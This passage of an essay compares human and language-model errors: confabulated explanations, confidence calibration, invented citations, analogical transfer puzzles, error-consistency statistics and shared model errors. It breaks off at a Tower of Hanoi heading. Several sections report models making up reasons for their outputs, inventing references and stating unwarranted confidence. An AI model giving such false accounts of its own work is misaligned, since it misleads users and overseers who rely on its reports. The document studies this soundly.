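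In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Lindsey ran an experiment similar to the face-swapping one. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a Claude model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also planted the internal activity for "bread" at an earlier point, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. This suggests that the model checked the word against its earlier activity, whereas most of Johansson's participants failed to check the swapped photograph against their earlier choice. But a stray "bread" is easier to notice than a swapped photograph, and in another test in the same study, the best models detected a planted idea only about 20% of the time.

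### Knowing when an answer is a guess

A person or model that recognised its guesses could mark them as guesses. Researchers measure this ability by asking for a confidence rating with each answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes calibration, which is whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, from sensitivity, which is whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it has no sensitivity, so its ratings can't be used to find its errors or to decide which questions it should decline.

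In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Trent Cash and colleagues compared people with several chatbots. In predicting Academy Award winners, ChatGPT's confidence matched its accuracy about as well as people's did, and it was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini's confidence matched its accuracy better than people's did, and it was about as good as people at separating right answers from wrong ones. Only the people were overconfident. The number of chatbot runs was small, and the researchers advise caution.

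Their next study, based on the drawing game Pictionary, gave a different result. Gemini recognised fewer than one of 20 sketches on average, but afterwards put the number at about 14. People who did worse than they had expected usually lowered their estimates. This difference matters more for confabulation than average overconfidence does, because someone who notices that they did badly can start to hedge or look things up.

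Other evidence on models is mixed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* describes both people and LLMs as overconfident, though modestly more confident when they are right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six recent models on guessing an author's age from an answer. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when they were wrong. This is one narrow task, and how well confidence tracks accuracy varies between tasks, but the result shows that even a recent model's confident tone may be no guide to whether its answer is right.

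A model's confidence may also reveal little about that model in particular. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that a model's estimate of how hard a question is predicted other models' performance about as well as its own. Nisbett and Wilson had similarly found that people's explanations of themselves were no better than an outsider's. But people do have private knowledge of other things, such as whether they have read a particular book.

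Models also favour their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave some wrong answers close to zero confidence when the answers came from the user, but as much as 60% when they came from the models themselves. People do something similar. In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues showed people their own arguments as if someone else had made them, and more than half of those who didn't spot the trick rejected the arguments. A model may therefore catch more of its errors if it reviews its answers as someone else's work, unless relabelling them just makes it doubt everything.

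Later training seems partly responsible for the overconfidence. Before GPT-4's developers trained it with human feedback, its probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and afterwards they matched less well. That earlier calibration is further evidence against a fundamental limitation, but the evidence covers only the model's internal probabilities, not the confidence that a chatbot states in words.

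### What the human record excuses

The human studies show that a false explanation doesn't imply an absence of reasoning. The split-brain patient gave a false reason for choosing the shovel, but the choice was a sensible response to the snow. Claude also gave a false account of how it did the addition, but its answer was correct. In both cases one process produced the answer and another produced the explanation, so a false explanation is weak evidence about the process that produced the answer.

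The same studies support a more modest skeptical claim, that a model's account of what it did is unreliable. People's accounts are unreliable too, which is why psychologists test them by experiment. Knowing that a shopper would have been equally mistaken doesn't help anyone who relies on a model's written reasoning to check for bias or misconduct.

Invented facts are harder to defend by comparison with human error. They don't show that a model knows nothing, any more than a false memory shows that a person knows nothing. But when people get references wrong, they commonly misreport a real paper, which does little to excuse a model for making one up. Frequent invention is still good evidence that the models in these studies are worse than a competent researcher at distinguishing what they remember from what merely sounds right.

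Amodei's existence proof is also weaker here than it looks, because human researchers work within institutions that can assume authors hardly ever invent sources. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and were later published in journals, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Editors and reviewers had never needed to check whether cited papers existed. Copies of one model can also repeat the same invention to many users, which makes the error harder to notice.

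Invented sources are easier to catch than human misquotations, however. A program can check whether a web page exists, but it takes a careful reader to check whether the page supports a claim. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking web addresses, the share of addresses confirmed as dead fell below 1% for all of them, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, so this remedy only works if the model acts on the tool's results. It also doesn't catch real pages that don't say what the model claims.

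None of this supports the idea that confabulation is a fundamental limit. A skeptic could still argue that models will never learn to recognise their own guesses, and can avoid false statements only by declining to answer or by having other software check their answers. The results for gpt-5-thinking-mini fit that view, since it declined half the questions and was still wrong on most of the rest. It would count against that view if later models, tested without tools, made fewer errors on the questions they answered while declining no more often.

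## Problems outside past experience

Skeptics often say that LLMs interpolate while people generalise. To interpolate is to estimate something that lies between known cases, such as the temperature at noon from readings at eleven and one. On this view, an LLM answers well only when a question falls between examples in its training text, whereas a person can learn a principle in one setting and apply it in another that looks quite different. Marcus drew a similar conclusion from his small networks in 1997. If it also holds for LLMs, the limitation would be fundamental, because more text would widen the range of questions they can answer but never enable them to go beyond it.

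Testing the claim requires questions outside the training text, but researchers rarely know exactly what that text contains. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, addressed this problem by keeping a task but changing one of its conventions, for example by asking for sums in base 9 instead of base 10. A system that has learned a general procedure should do about equally well on both. GPT-4 and the other models they tested beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did worse than on the ordinary ones, which suggests that their skill depended partly on familiar conditions. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* reports a similar weakness on tasks that are rare in training text, though it disclaims any finding of "fundamental incapabilities". GPT-4 got much better at decoding shifted alphabets, one of the rare tasks, when it wrote out its steps.

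When a system performs worse on unfamiliar versions of a problem, this shows that it relies on what it already knows. People do too, and psychologists have spent a century studying how far human learning carries over to new problems.

### The doctor and the general

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour. A doctor has rays that can destroy the tumour, but rays of that strength would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would affect neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Of 50 students who saw only the puzzle, 8% found it.

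Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Small groups can safely use the mined roads to it, but a large force would set off the mines, so he splits his army and sends the groups down different roads at the same time. When students could look back at the story and knew it might help, 76% solved the tumour puzzle.

Fewer students solved the puzzle when they had to notice the connection for themselves. In a later experiment, 27 students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant stories for what they thought was a memory test, and then tried the tumour puzzle. Gick and Holyoak told 12 of them that one of the stories might help, and 11 of those found the solution. Only 3 of the other 15 did, and two of those three said they had not thought of using the stories. The two groups remembered the fortress story about equally well. When another set of students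 memorised only the fortress story, 43% solved the puzzle without a hint, and the hint raised the total to 76%.

Pedone (2001) summarised these experiments and a follow-up from 1983. About 10% of people solved the puzzle with no story, about 30% solved it with the story but no hint, and roughly another 50% solved it after the hint. So most people could use the analogy, but many needed the hint to notice it. If a model misses an analogy like this without a hint, that is weak evidence that it can't reason by analogy. The likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4, because about 70% of people missed it too. Missing it after a hint would be stronger evidence, with a ratio of up to 5, because only about a fifth of people did so.

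Detterman (1993) argued that people hardly ever transfer what they learn from one situation to another, although he admitted that the history of invention seems to show the opposite. Invention can still happen when transfer is rare, because a society needs only one person to notice a useful analogy and tell everyone else. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, reviewed a century of research and rejected the idea of a single human transfer rate. They distinguished nine ways in which a new situation can differ from the original one, and found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions. For many important questions, however, nobody had tested the critical conditions. The research therefore provides no general figure for how well people generalise.

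In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu tried the tumour puzzle on GPT-3. Given only the puzzle, GPT-3 suggested injecting a radioactive source into the tumour. When the researchers gave it the fortress story first, it produced the intended solution and correctly matched the general to the doctor and the army to the rays. It suggested the injection again when they added two irrelevant stories, but produced the intended solution when they told it to consider the stories.

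This resembles the human pattern, although these demonstrations provide no success rates. The tumour puzzle is famous, so GPT-3 may have repeated a published answer when given the fortress story, but stories from a different study led to similar results. GPT-3 also had an easier task than the students who had memorised their stories, because its prompt contained the stories. It had no memory of past conversations to search for a useful analogy.

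### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

Letter strings allow a more controlled test. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter changes to the next one in the alphabet. Harder versions add differences between the example and the new string, such as doubled letters or a reversed order.

Webb and colleagues gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students', and it tended to do worse on the same kinds of puzzle as they did (a correlation of 0.70). The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without any direct training on the task.

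Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that similar puzzles might be available online, so they kept the puzzles but told solvers to use a shuffled alphabet.

The shuffled alphabet began with x y l k w b f z t, and a later stretch of it ran j r q a h v g m.

In one puzzle that uses a reordered alphabet, q a h v becomes q a h m, and the task is to change k w b f in the same way. In this alphabet, v is followed by g and then m, so the last letter has moved forward two places. The letter two places after f is t, so the answer is k w b t. GPT-3 did worse on these puzzles than on those that use the ordinary alphabet.

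Lewis and Mitchell (2024) extended the test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replacing the letters with symbols. They tested about 260 people recruited online. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over ordinary and altered alphabets.

| Added differences | People | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
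|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 49% | 45% |
| One | 36% | 33% | 27% |
| Two | 32% | 19% | 22% |
| Three | 26% | 16% | 20% |

On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy dropped sharply on the altered ones, as the interpolation claim predicts. But on puzzles with one added difference, people were wrong almost two thirds of the time. A model's error on those puzzles has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.6, compared with about 4 on the simplest ones. GPT-3's 33% also makes it look better than it should, because that figure excludes the symbol alphabets, on which people did much worse.

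Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better than the Los Angeles students on the simplest puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, so GPT-3's original lead depended partly on which people it was compared with.

### Was counting the obstacle?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models were failing at counting. Puzzles with a shuffled alphabet require working out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and LLMs of the time were bad at that. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. Without being told to, it used programs to look up the letters' positions, and solved 70 of 120 puzzles. This was not significantly different from human accuracy, whereas GPT-4 without programs did significantly worse than people. Results were nearly the same with a newly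 shuffled alphabet, so the model was probably not recalling published answers.

Some of the 50 wrong answers were also defensible. In one puzzle, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the solver has to apply the same change to h r q a j. If the rule is to sort the letters into the shuffled order, the answer is j r q a h, which the researchers counted as correct. But swapping the second and fourth letters also explains the example, and gives h a q r j. Webb and colleagues found a valid alternative rule behind 46% of the model's errors, compared with 39% of human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier data.

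Some evidence supports the reply, because GPT-4 failed much less often once it had programs to help. But the researchers changed two things at once, since GPT-4 could also write out its reasoning when it had programs and was told to give only its answer when it didn't. The best evidence that counting was the obstacle comes from ten puzzles that required extending a sequence by a jump of two places. GPT-4 used a program to measure the jump in only one of them, and that was the only one it got right.

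There is also evidence against the counting explanation. Lewis and Mitchell asked the models to name the letter before or after a given letter in each altered alphabet, and the models usually could. They might still have failed to do this in the middle of a larger problem without writing anything down. But counting can't easily explain the results on another kind of puzzle, in which the solver works out the rule behind a grid of digits and fills in a blank. When the researchers moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%. GPT-4 could correctly say where the blank was in a simple grid, so it had not just misread the layout. People scored 72% on the original grids and 77% on the altered ones, so the fact that people also make mistakes does not account for GPT-4's drop.

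### What later models do

These models are all obsolete, and no one seems to have published results from the same test for the leading models of 2025 or 2026. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still relies on the results for GPT-3 through GPT-4. The evidence on somewhat newer models is mixed. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes a related test in which Claude 3 matched people but two other models did not.

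*Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) compared 42 children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Children and adults easily transferred their analogy solving from the Latin alphabet to Greek letters and a list of symbols, but the models did not. The conditions differed slightly, because people saw the Greek letters while the models saw the letters' names spelled out.

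*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) offers a clue to where the difficulty lies, although it tested only small models and the ordinary alphabet. After two worked examples, the models could usually move the last letter of a string forward one place in the alphabet, but they had more trouble moving the first letter back one place. On that harder task, one model from Google's Gemma family always copied the unchanged last letter correctly but got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time. It had apparently learned which part of the string stays the same, but failed either at stepping backwards through the alphabet or at inferring that it should. If the stepping was the problem, this result supports the idea that seeing an analogy and finding a letter's neighbour are separate abilities.

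Reasoning models write out their steps by default and can often run programs. This kind of help brought GPT-4 to about human accuracy, so its unaided scores are probably a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Even a perfect score would not show that a model had found the general rule. Suppose a puzzle's rule is to remove the smallest shape, and the smallest shape in every example happens to be red. A model that removes the red shape will be right on all of these examples but wrong when the smallest shape is another colour.

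Melanie Mitchell and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute looked for shortcuts of this kind. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, they found that reasoning models can do very well on analogy-like visual puzzles by relying on surface features. The rules that models gave for their solutions also captured the intended idea less often than the rules people gave. This matters because two systems with the same score could perform very differently on the next set of puzzles.

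However, a stated rule may not be the one that produced the answer, as with Claude's explanation of how it added and the shoppers' reasons for choosing stockings. The two answers to the sorting puzzle also show that an unintended rule is not always worse than the intended one. Changing the suspected surface feature and checking whether the answer changes would be a more direct test than asking for the rule.

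Original results also bear on the claim that models only interpolate. Quanta reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Since no one had solved it before, the model could not have copied the solution from its training text. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, still thinks that reasoning models work by "approximate retrieval", a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He may be right about the mechanism, but if combining known pieces into a new proof counts as interpolation, then interpolation can produce original research, and calling interpolation a ceiling tells us little about what models will be unable to do.

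### Learning a new rule from a few examples

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested how people learn a small invented language. If "dax" means a red circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, someone who learns that "zup" means a yellow circle can work out that "zup fep" means three yellow circles without having seen the phrase before. People learned such words and rules from a few examples and usually combined them correctly.

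The participants' errors were systematic. Some people assumed that every word stood for exactly one circle. Others kept the circles in the same order as the words even when the rule required a different order. These are reasonable guesses about an unknown language, because many real words name one thing and speakers often mention events in the order they happen. Such expectations helped people learn quickly but sometimes misled them.

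Lake and Baroni then trained a small transformer on a long series of invented languages of this kind. Afterwards it could learn a new one from the same few examples about as well as people could, and it made similar errors. This counts against the claim that neural networks can't combine familiar parts in new ways. But the network's training had included many similar languages, so a skeptic can say it was interpolating between tasks instead of between sentences. People had no practice with these invented languages, although they had spent years using real ones.

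### Sutskever's claim

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence, said that models generalise much worse than people. His opinion deserves attention because he helped build these systems, but his claim can mean two things.

The claim that people reliably solve problems far from their experience while models don't is stronger than the evidence for it. In one experiment, most students who had memorised a story about capturing a fortress failed, minutes later, to apply its solution to a similar problem about treating a tumour. People did better than models on letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet and on matrix puzzles with the blank moved, but those results come from old models that mostly answered without written reasoning.

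The claim is much stronger if it means that models need far more examples than people do to reach the same level of skill. GPT-3's training text contained over 400 billion tokens, or roughly 300 billion words. That is more than a thousand times the 220 million or so words that a person would hear or read in twenty years at 30,000 words a day. Webb and colleagues, who defend GPT-3's ability to reason by analogy, concede that it received orders of magnitude more language than any person, and call that ability "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence". People don't share this weakness, since nobody needs hundreds of billions of words to learn to talk.

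### Is the comparison of examples fair?

Counting words exaggerates the difference in some ways. GPT-3's text covered far more subjects than any one person studies, so the amount it needed for a single skill may be much smaller than the total. People also learn from seeing, touching and moving things, and from asking questions or trying experiments when they are confused, none of which a word count includes.

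A student who learns a card game from one explanation already knows what turns, rules and winning are. An LLM has to learn that background from text during training, but afterwards it can also learn a new task from a single example, as GPT-3 did with letter strings. Comparing the student's one explanation with the model's entire training therefore counts the model's preparation but not the student's. A fairer comparison would either include the student's whole upbringing or count only the examples that each needs for the new task.

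Evolution may also have done some of the learning in advance. Hundreds of millions of years of selection produced infant brains that are already organised for seeing and moving. But the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained LLM. Its roughly 3 billion base pairs carry at most 2 bits each, or about 750 megabytes in total. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers, which at two bytes each take up about 350 gigabytes, over 450 times as much. Evolution could have supplied a good way of learning and some useful expectations, but not a large store of facts and solved problems.

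Evolution cannot have prepared people specifically for algebra or computer programming, which are far too recent. Students still learn them from a few textbooks and a few hundred exercises, so the human advantage over AI models in these subjects probably comes from a better general way of learning, together with knowledge gained since birth. If so, developers might be able to find a better way to train models too, but the evidence does not show whether they could do so without abandoning the current approach.

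Needing more examples limits a model's skill when examples are scarce and answers are hard to check, as with a rare disease or a newly founded company. A person with relevant experience may learn enough from a handful of cases, while a model that needs thousands will never get them. The same need doesn't have to limit skill in mathematics or programming, where developers can produce practice problems in large numbers because a computer can check whether a proof is valid or a program works.

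## Which items people and models get wrong

Suppose a person and a model each get 20 questions out of 100 wrong. Their error rates are equal whether they miss the same 20 questions or entirely different ones. The strength of the reply that people make mistakes too depends on how much their errors overlap.

As with the wine-glass and soup questions, an error that few people make is much stronger evidence against a model than one that most people make. Someone who defends a model by quoting only the average human error rate may be excusing its failure on an easy question because people fail on hard ones.

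### Measuring shared errors

Two systems that are usually right will agree on most questions even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare raters. They call the result error consistency. Two systems agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are *p* and *q* and their errors are independent, then

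expected agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems that are each 80% accurate should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of items by chance. If they actually agree on 74%, kappa is (0.74 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. They then both fail 7 items out of 100, compared with the 4 expected by chance. Kappa would be 1 if they failed exactly the same items, and −0.25 if they never failed the same one.

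Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, relate kappa to copying. Two equally accurate systems would have a kappa of 0.19 if one copied the other on 19% of items and answered the rest independently.

Kappa ignores which wrong answer each system gives. If a person takes a blurred cat for a dog and a model takes it for a truck, kappa counts them as agreeing. A high kappa also doesn't prove that two systems work the same way, since two sorting programs can follow different steps and always return the same list. A low kappa is better evidence of a difference, but lapses of attention also lower it, so the kappa between a model and a person needs to be compared with the kappa between two people.

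### Distorted images

Researchers first used error consistency on image recognition. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that people were far better than neural networks at recognising distorted pictures, but they had shown different people different pictures, so they could not compare errors picture by picture. The 2020 study used data from ten people who had all seen the same line drawings, silhouettes and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose among 16 categories. Error consistency was even higher among sixteen networks of the standard design of the time than among people. Error consistency between networks and people was close to chance on the line drawings and the mixed pictures.

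*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 52 models, 90 people and 17 kinds of altered image. The best models were now more accurate than people on most kinds. More accurate models also made more human-like errors on five kinds, including sketches and silhouettes, but not on the other twelve. Noisy Student, a model trained on 300 million images, was clearly more accurate than people overall but had low error consistency with them. CLIP, trained on 400 million images with captions, came much closer to the human pattern of errors.

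Those models are now old, and people might have done better with more than a fifth of a second per picture, but later work supports both findings. *LAION-C* (2025) tested vision models on newly designed distortions that were probably absent from their training data, and found that the best models matched or slightly beat people. Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to published kappa values and found that the general difference between people and machines held up, although many of the differences between models could have been due to chance.

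Some images in the 2021 collection were so distorted that people could only guess. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, excluded these and regrouped the rest by how hard people had found them. None of the models they tested, all of older types, came close to the agreement between two people. On mildly distorted images, though, several models came close to people on a different measure, how often two systems that were both wrong chose the same wrong category.

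In the latest measurement, *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including much newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 80 of the silhouettes from the earlier experiments. The average kappa between two people was 0.489. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, 30 scored below this average, typically at about 78% of it. The other four equalled or exceeded it, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest.

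Most of the models surpassed human accuracy, but only a few have a human error pattern, and those few are still neural networks. This result covers only silhouettes, one of the five kinds of image on which accuracy and human-like errors were already rising together in 2021. Nobody seems to have retested such recent models on the other twelve kinds. With only 80 images in the test, luck probably raised the best few of the 45 scores somewhat. The human pattern is also only loosely defined, because kappa between individual people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812.

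### The same kinds of mistake on different puzzles

ARC is a collection of reasoning puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. The most frequent human mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red, which follows a simpler rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

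LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, searched for the rules behind thousands of such mistakes. They used wrong answers from 1,387 people and two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the latter run at low, medium and high reasoning effort. For each wrong answer, they started with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly and had an LLM suggest changes to a few of its lines. They kept a changed program only if it reproduced the wrong answer, though on larger grids they allowed a square or two to differ. The programs they kept accounted for about half of the human errors and between 51% and 63% of the models' errors.

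On the main set of puzzles, the programs behind human errors were 19% shorter than the correct ones. Because the procedure could shorten a program but never lengthen it, the researchers also ran it on correct answers as a control, and those programs were only 5% shorter. The models oversimplified too. Compared with the same kind of control, Qwen's error programs were 12% shorter, and GPT-OSS's were 19% shorter at high effort and 29% shorter at low effort.

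People and models also sometimes settled for a rule that fitted only some of the examples. Such rules accounted for about 21% of the human errors that the method could explain. On 56 puzzles that people and every version of the models sometimes failed, the figure for models ranged from 20% for GPT-OSS at low effort to 40% for Qwen. LeGris and colleagues compare this to satisficing, which means accepting a good enough answer instead of searching for the best one. The effort settings provide direct evidence that limited computation leads GPT-OSS to simplify, but applying the same explanation to people remains a reasonable guess.

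People and models tended to fail different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, the correlation between people's success rates and a model's was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. The second range may overstate how similar different models are, because three of the four are GPT-OSS at different effort settings. The puzzles are also public, so a model may have solved some that people find hard only because they were in its training data.

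Still, people and models can make the same kind of mistake on different puzzles. A solver simplifies when the full rule takes too much effort to find, and which rules are hard to find depends on the solver. A person can see at a glance that a pattern is symmetrical, while a model that receives the grid as rows of numbers has to compare them piece by piece. The same model might easily count forty coloured squares where a person loses track. The model would then oversimplify the symmetry puzzles, and the person would oversimplify the counting puzzles. For the same reason, the finding by Richardson and colleagues that human-like fallacies make up a larger share of stronger models' errors doesn't show that these models fail the same problems as people.

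LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors on the same puzzle. A classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen model error as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human error, so guessing would score 0.5. The classifiers scored 0.68 to 0.77 on errors from GPT-OSS at low and medium effort. They scored only 0.57 to 0.63 on errors from Qwen and from GPT-OSS at high effort, which was not reliably better than guessing.

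The stronger models' errors may therefore be more like human errors, but a weak classifier is poor evidence of that. The classifiers used only counts of the operations each program had gained or lost. They also covered only errors the method could explain, which leaves out about half, perhaps including the strangest. An LLM proposed all the programs, so it may have given similar explanations for mistakes that people and models made in different ways.

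### Wrong answers that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 LLMs to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their designs and developers differed.

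Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options tempt almost everyone, including people. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise the figures, since good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. But *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* also reports that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions.

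Overlapping training data is a likely cause of shared errors, though the genetics study could not establish this. The evidence is better for image models. Geirhos and colleagues found that two networks of different designs trained on the same pictures made more similar errors than two networks of the same design trained on very different pictures. If this is also true of LLMs, an error that many of them share may come from their training data, and developers could correct it with different data.

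### Easy for people, hard for models

People usually expect someone who can solve a hard problem to solve an easy one of the same kind. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether this holds for LLMs. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families questions on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting text. They rated each question's difficulty by how often people expected an average person to fail it.

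Models did worse on questions that people considered harder, so people's judgments of difficulty were useful for predicting model errors. But the models still made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty, however low. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy ones. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model.

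Later studies of language tasks have mixed results on whether people and models find the same items hard. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people found the words "loll" and "illicit" in word puzzles, while the models missed both about 98% of the time. Doubled letters may be hard for LLMs because they process text in chunks of several letters. But *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that larger models came closer than smaller ones to people's ranking of sentence structures by difficulty.

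In the Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026), models were generally more accurate on items where more of the human answers were right. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items for which all three human answers were wrong. Some of those human errors were probably lapses, since each item had only three answers, but the result shows that a strong model can solve many items that people miss.

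The mismatch is much larger in some visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports results on 85 items, including counting faces and connected shapes. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Without the pictures, GPT-5.5 scored 2.4%. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026), people scored between 79% and 87%, depending on how many labels they had to choose from, and GPT-5 scored 38% or below.

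People missed only 3.9% of the items in the first of these tests, so a model's failure on a typical item has a likelihood ratio of up to about 26 as evidence that it lacks the visual ability in question. Human error therefore doesn't excuse these failures. The existence proof still applies, though, because blind people could not do these tasks either and plainly do human-level work, so failing them isn't evidence of a general lack of intelligence.

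### Causes, predictions and checks

If people and models get different items wrong, that is some evidence that their errors have different causes, and this difference can remain even when their accuracy is similar. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compares how people and models from a ten-year period described photographs. Recent models made fewer errors of every type, but they still sometimes relied on different parts of a picture than people did. This weakens the diagnostic version of the reply that people err too. If a person fails from inattention and a model fails because it relied on the wrong part of the picture, we can infer little about the model's ability from the person's.

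The mismatch also makes errors harder to predict. People decide whether to check an answer partly by how hard the question seems, which is a poor guide if models fail easy questions. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether models' answers were right, and they often accepted wrong ones. They came close to being reliable only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. Users can learn from experience that a model is bad at counting things in pictures, but such experience doesn't help with failures that follow no obvious pattern.

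However, people and models can check each other's work better when they make different errors. If a person and a model are each 80% accurate and the kappa between them is 0.19, both are wrong on 7 items in 100, so each is right on 13 of the other's 20 errors. If kappa is 0.6, both are wrong on nearly 14 items, and each can correct only about 6 of the other's errors. A model that failed exactly as people do would be easier to understand but nearly useless for checking their work.

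By the same reasoning, one LLM is a weaker check on another than it seems. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on four-option questions and choose the same answer. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, that answer would be wrong 2% of the time. If kappa between them were 0.6 (an invented figure) and they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both were wrong, as in Kim's data, it would be wrong about 10% of the time. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their errors as correct whenever it had made the same ones.

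### When a mismatch points to a ceiling

A model can fail different items from people and still be better overall, so a mismatch in errors doesn't by itself imply a fundamental limitation. Thirty of the models in the silhouette test were more accurate than people, even though their errors resembled people's errors less than people's errors resemble each other's. A mismatch starts to suggest a fundamental limitation when models keep failing the same items as developers add data, computing power and training. Even then, it matters for human-level work only if that work depends on those items and models have no other way to do them.

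GPT-4's lack of progress on easy questions looked like a failure of this sort. But Zhou and colleagues suggested that developers had been trying to raise overall scores, perhaps with harder training material, and had not tried to make models reliable on easy questions. If nobody has seriously tried to fix a failure, finding it again in the next generation of models is weak evidence that it can't be fixed. Failures shared by models of many designs would be stronger evidence if those models had not learned from much of the same data.

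Some failures that once seemed characteristic of neural networks have already shrunk. The best vision models caught up with people on distorted images within a few years, and LeGris and colleagues note that the most capable models now solve nearly all of the original ARC puzzles. The tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers* are a better candidate for a lasting limit, because people found them easy and leading models in 2026 did very badly on them, though there is only one round of results so far. The case for a lasting limit on this kind of vision would be much stronger if models still scored near 10% after extensive training on similar tasks.

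## The Tower of Hanoi: errors in long procedures

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes, the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move N discs, the solver moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to its destination, and then moves the other N − 1 on top of it. The same method works for each smaller stack, so every extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one:

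moves(N) = 2 × moves(N − 1) + 1 = 2^N − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three discs, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. Since the method stays the same, larger puzzles mainly test whether a solver can follow a long procedure without making a mistake. When reasoning models failed this test in 2025, skeptics saw evidence of a fundamental limit, and defenders replied that people would fail too.

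### Apple's experiment

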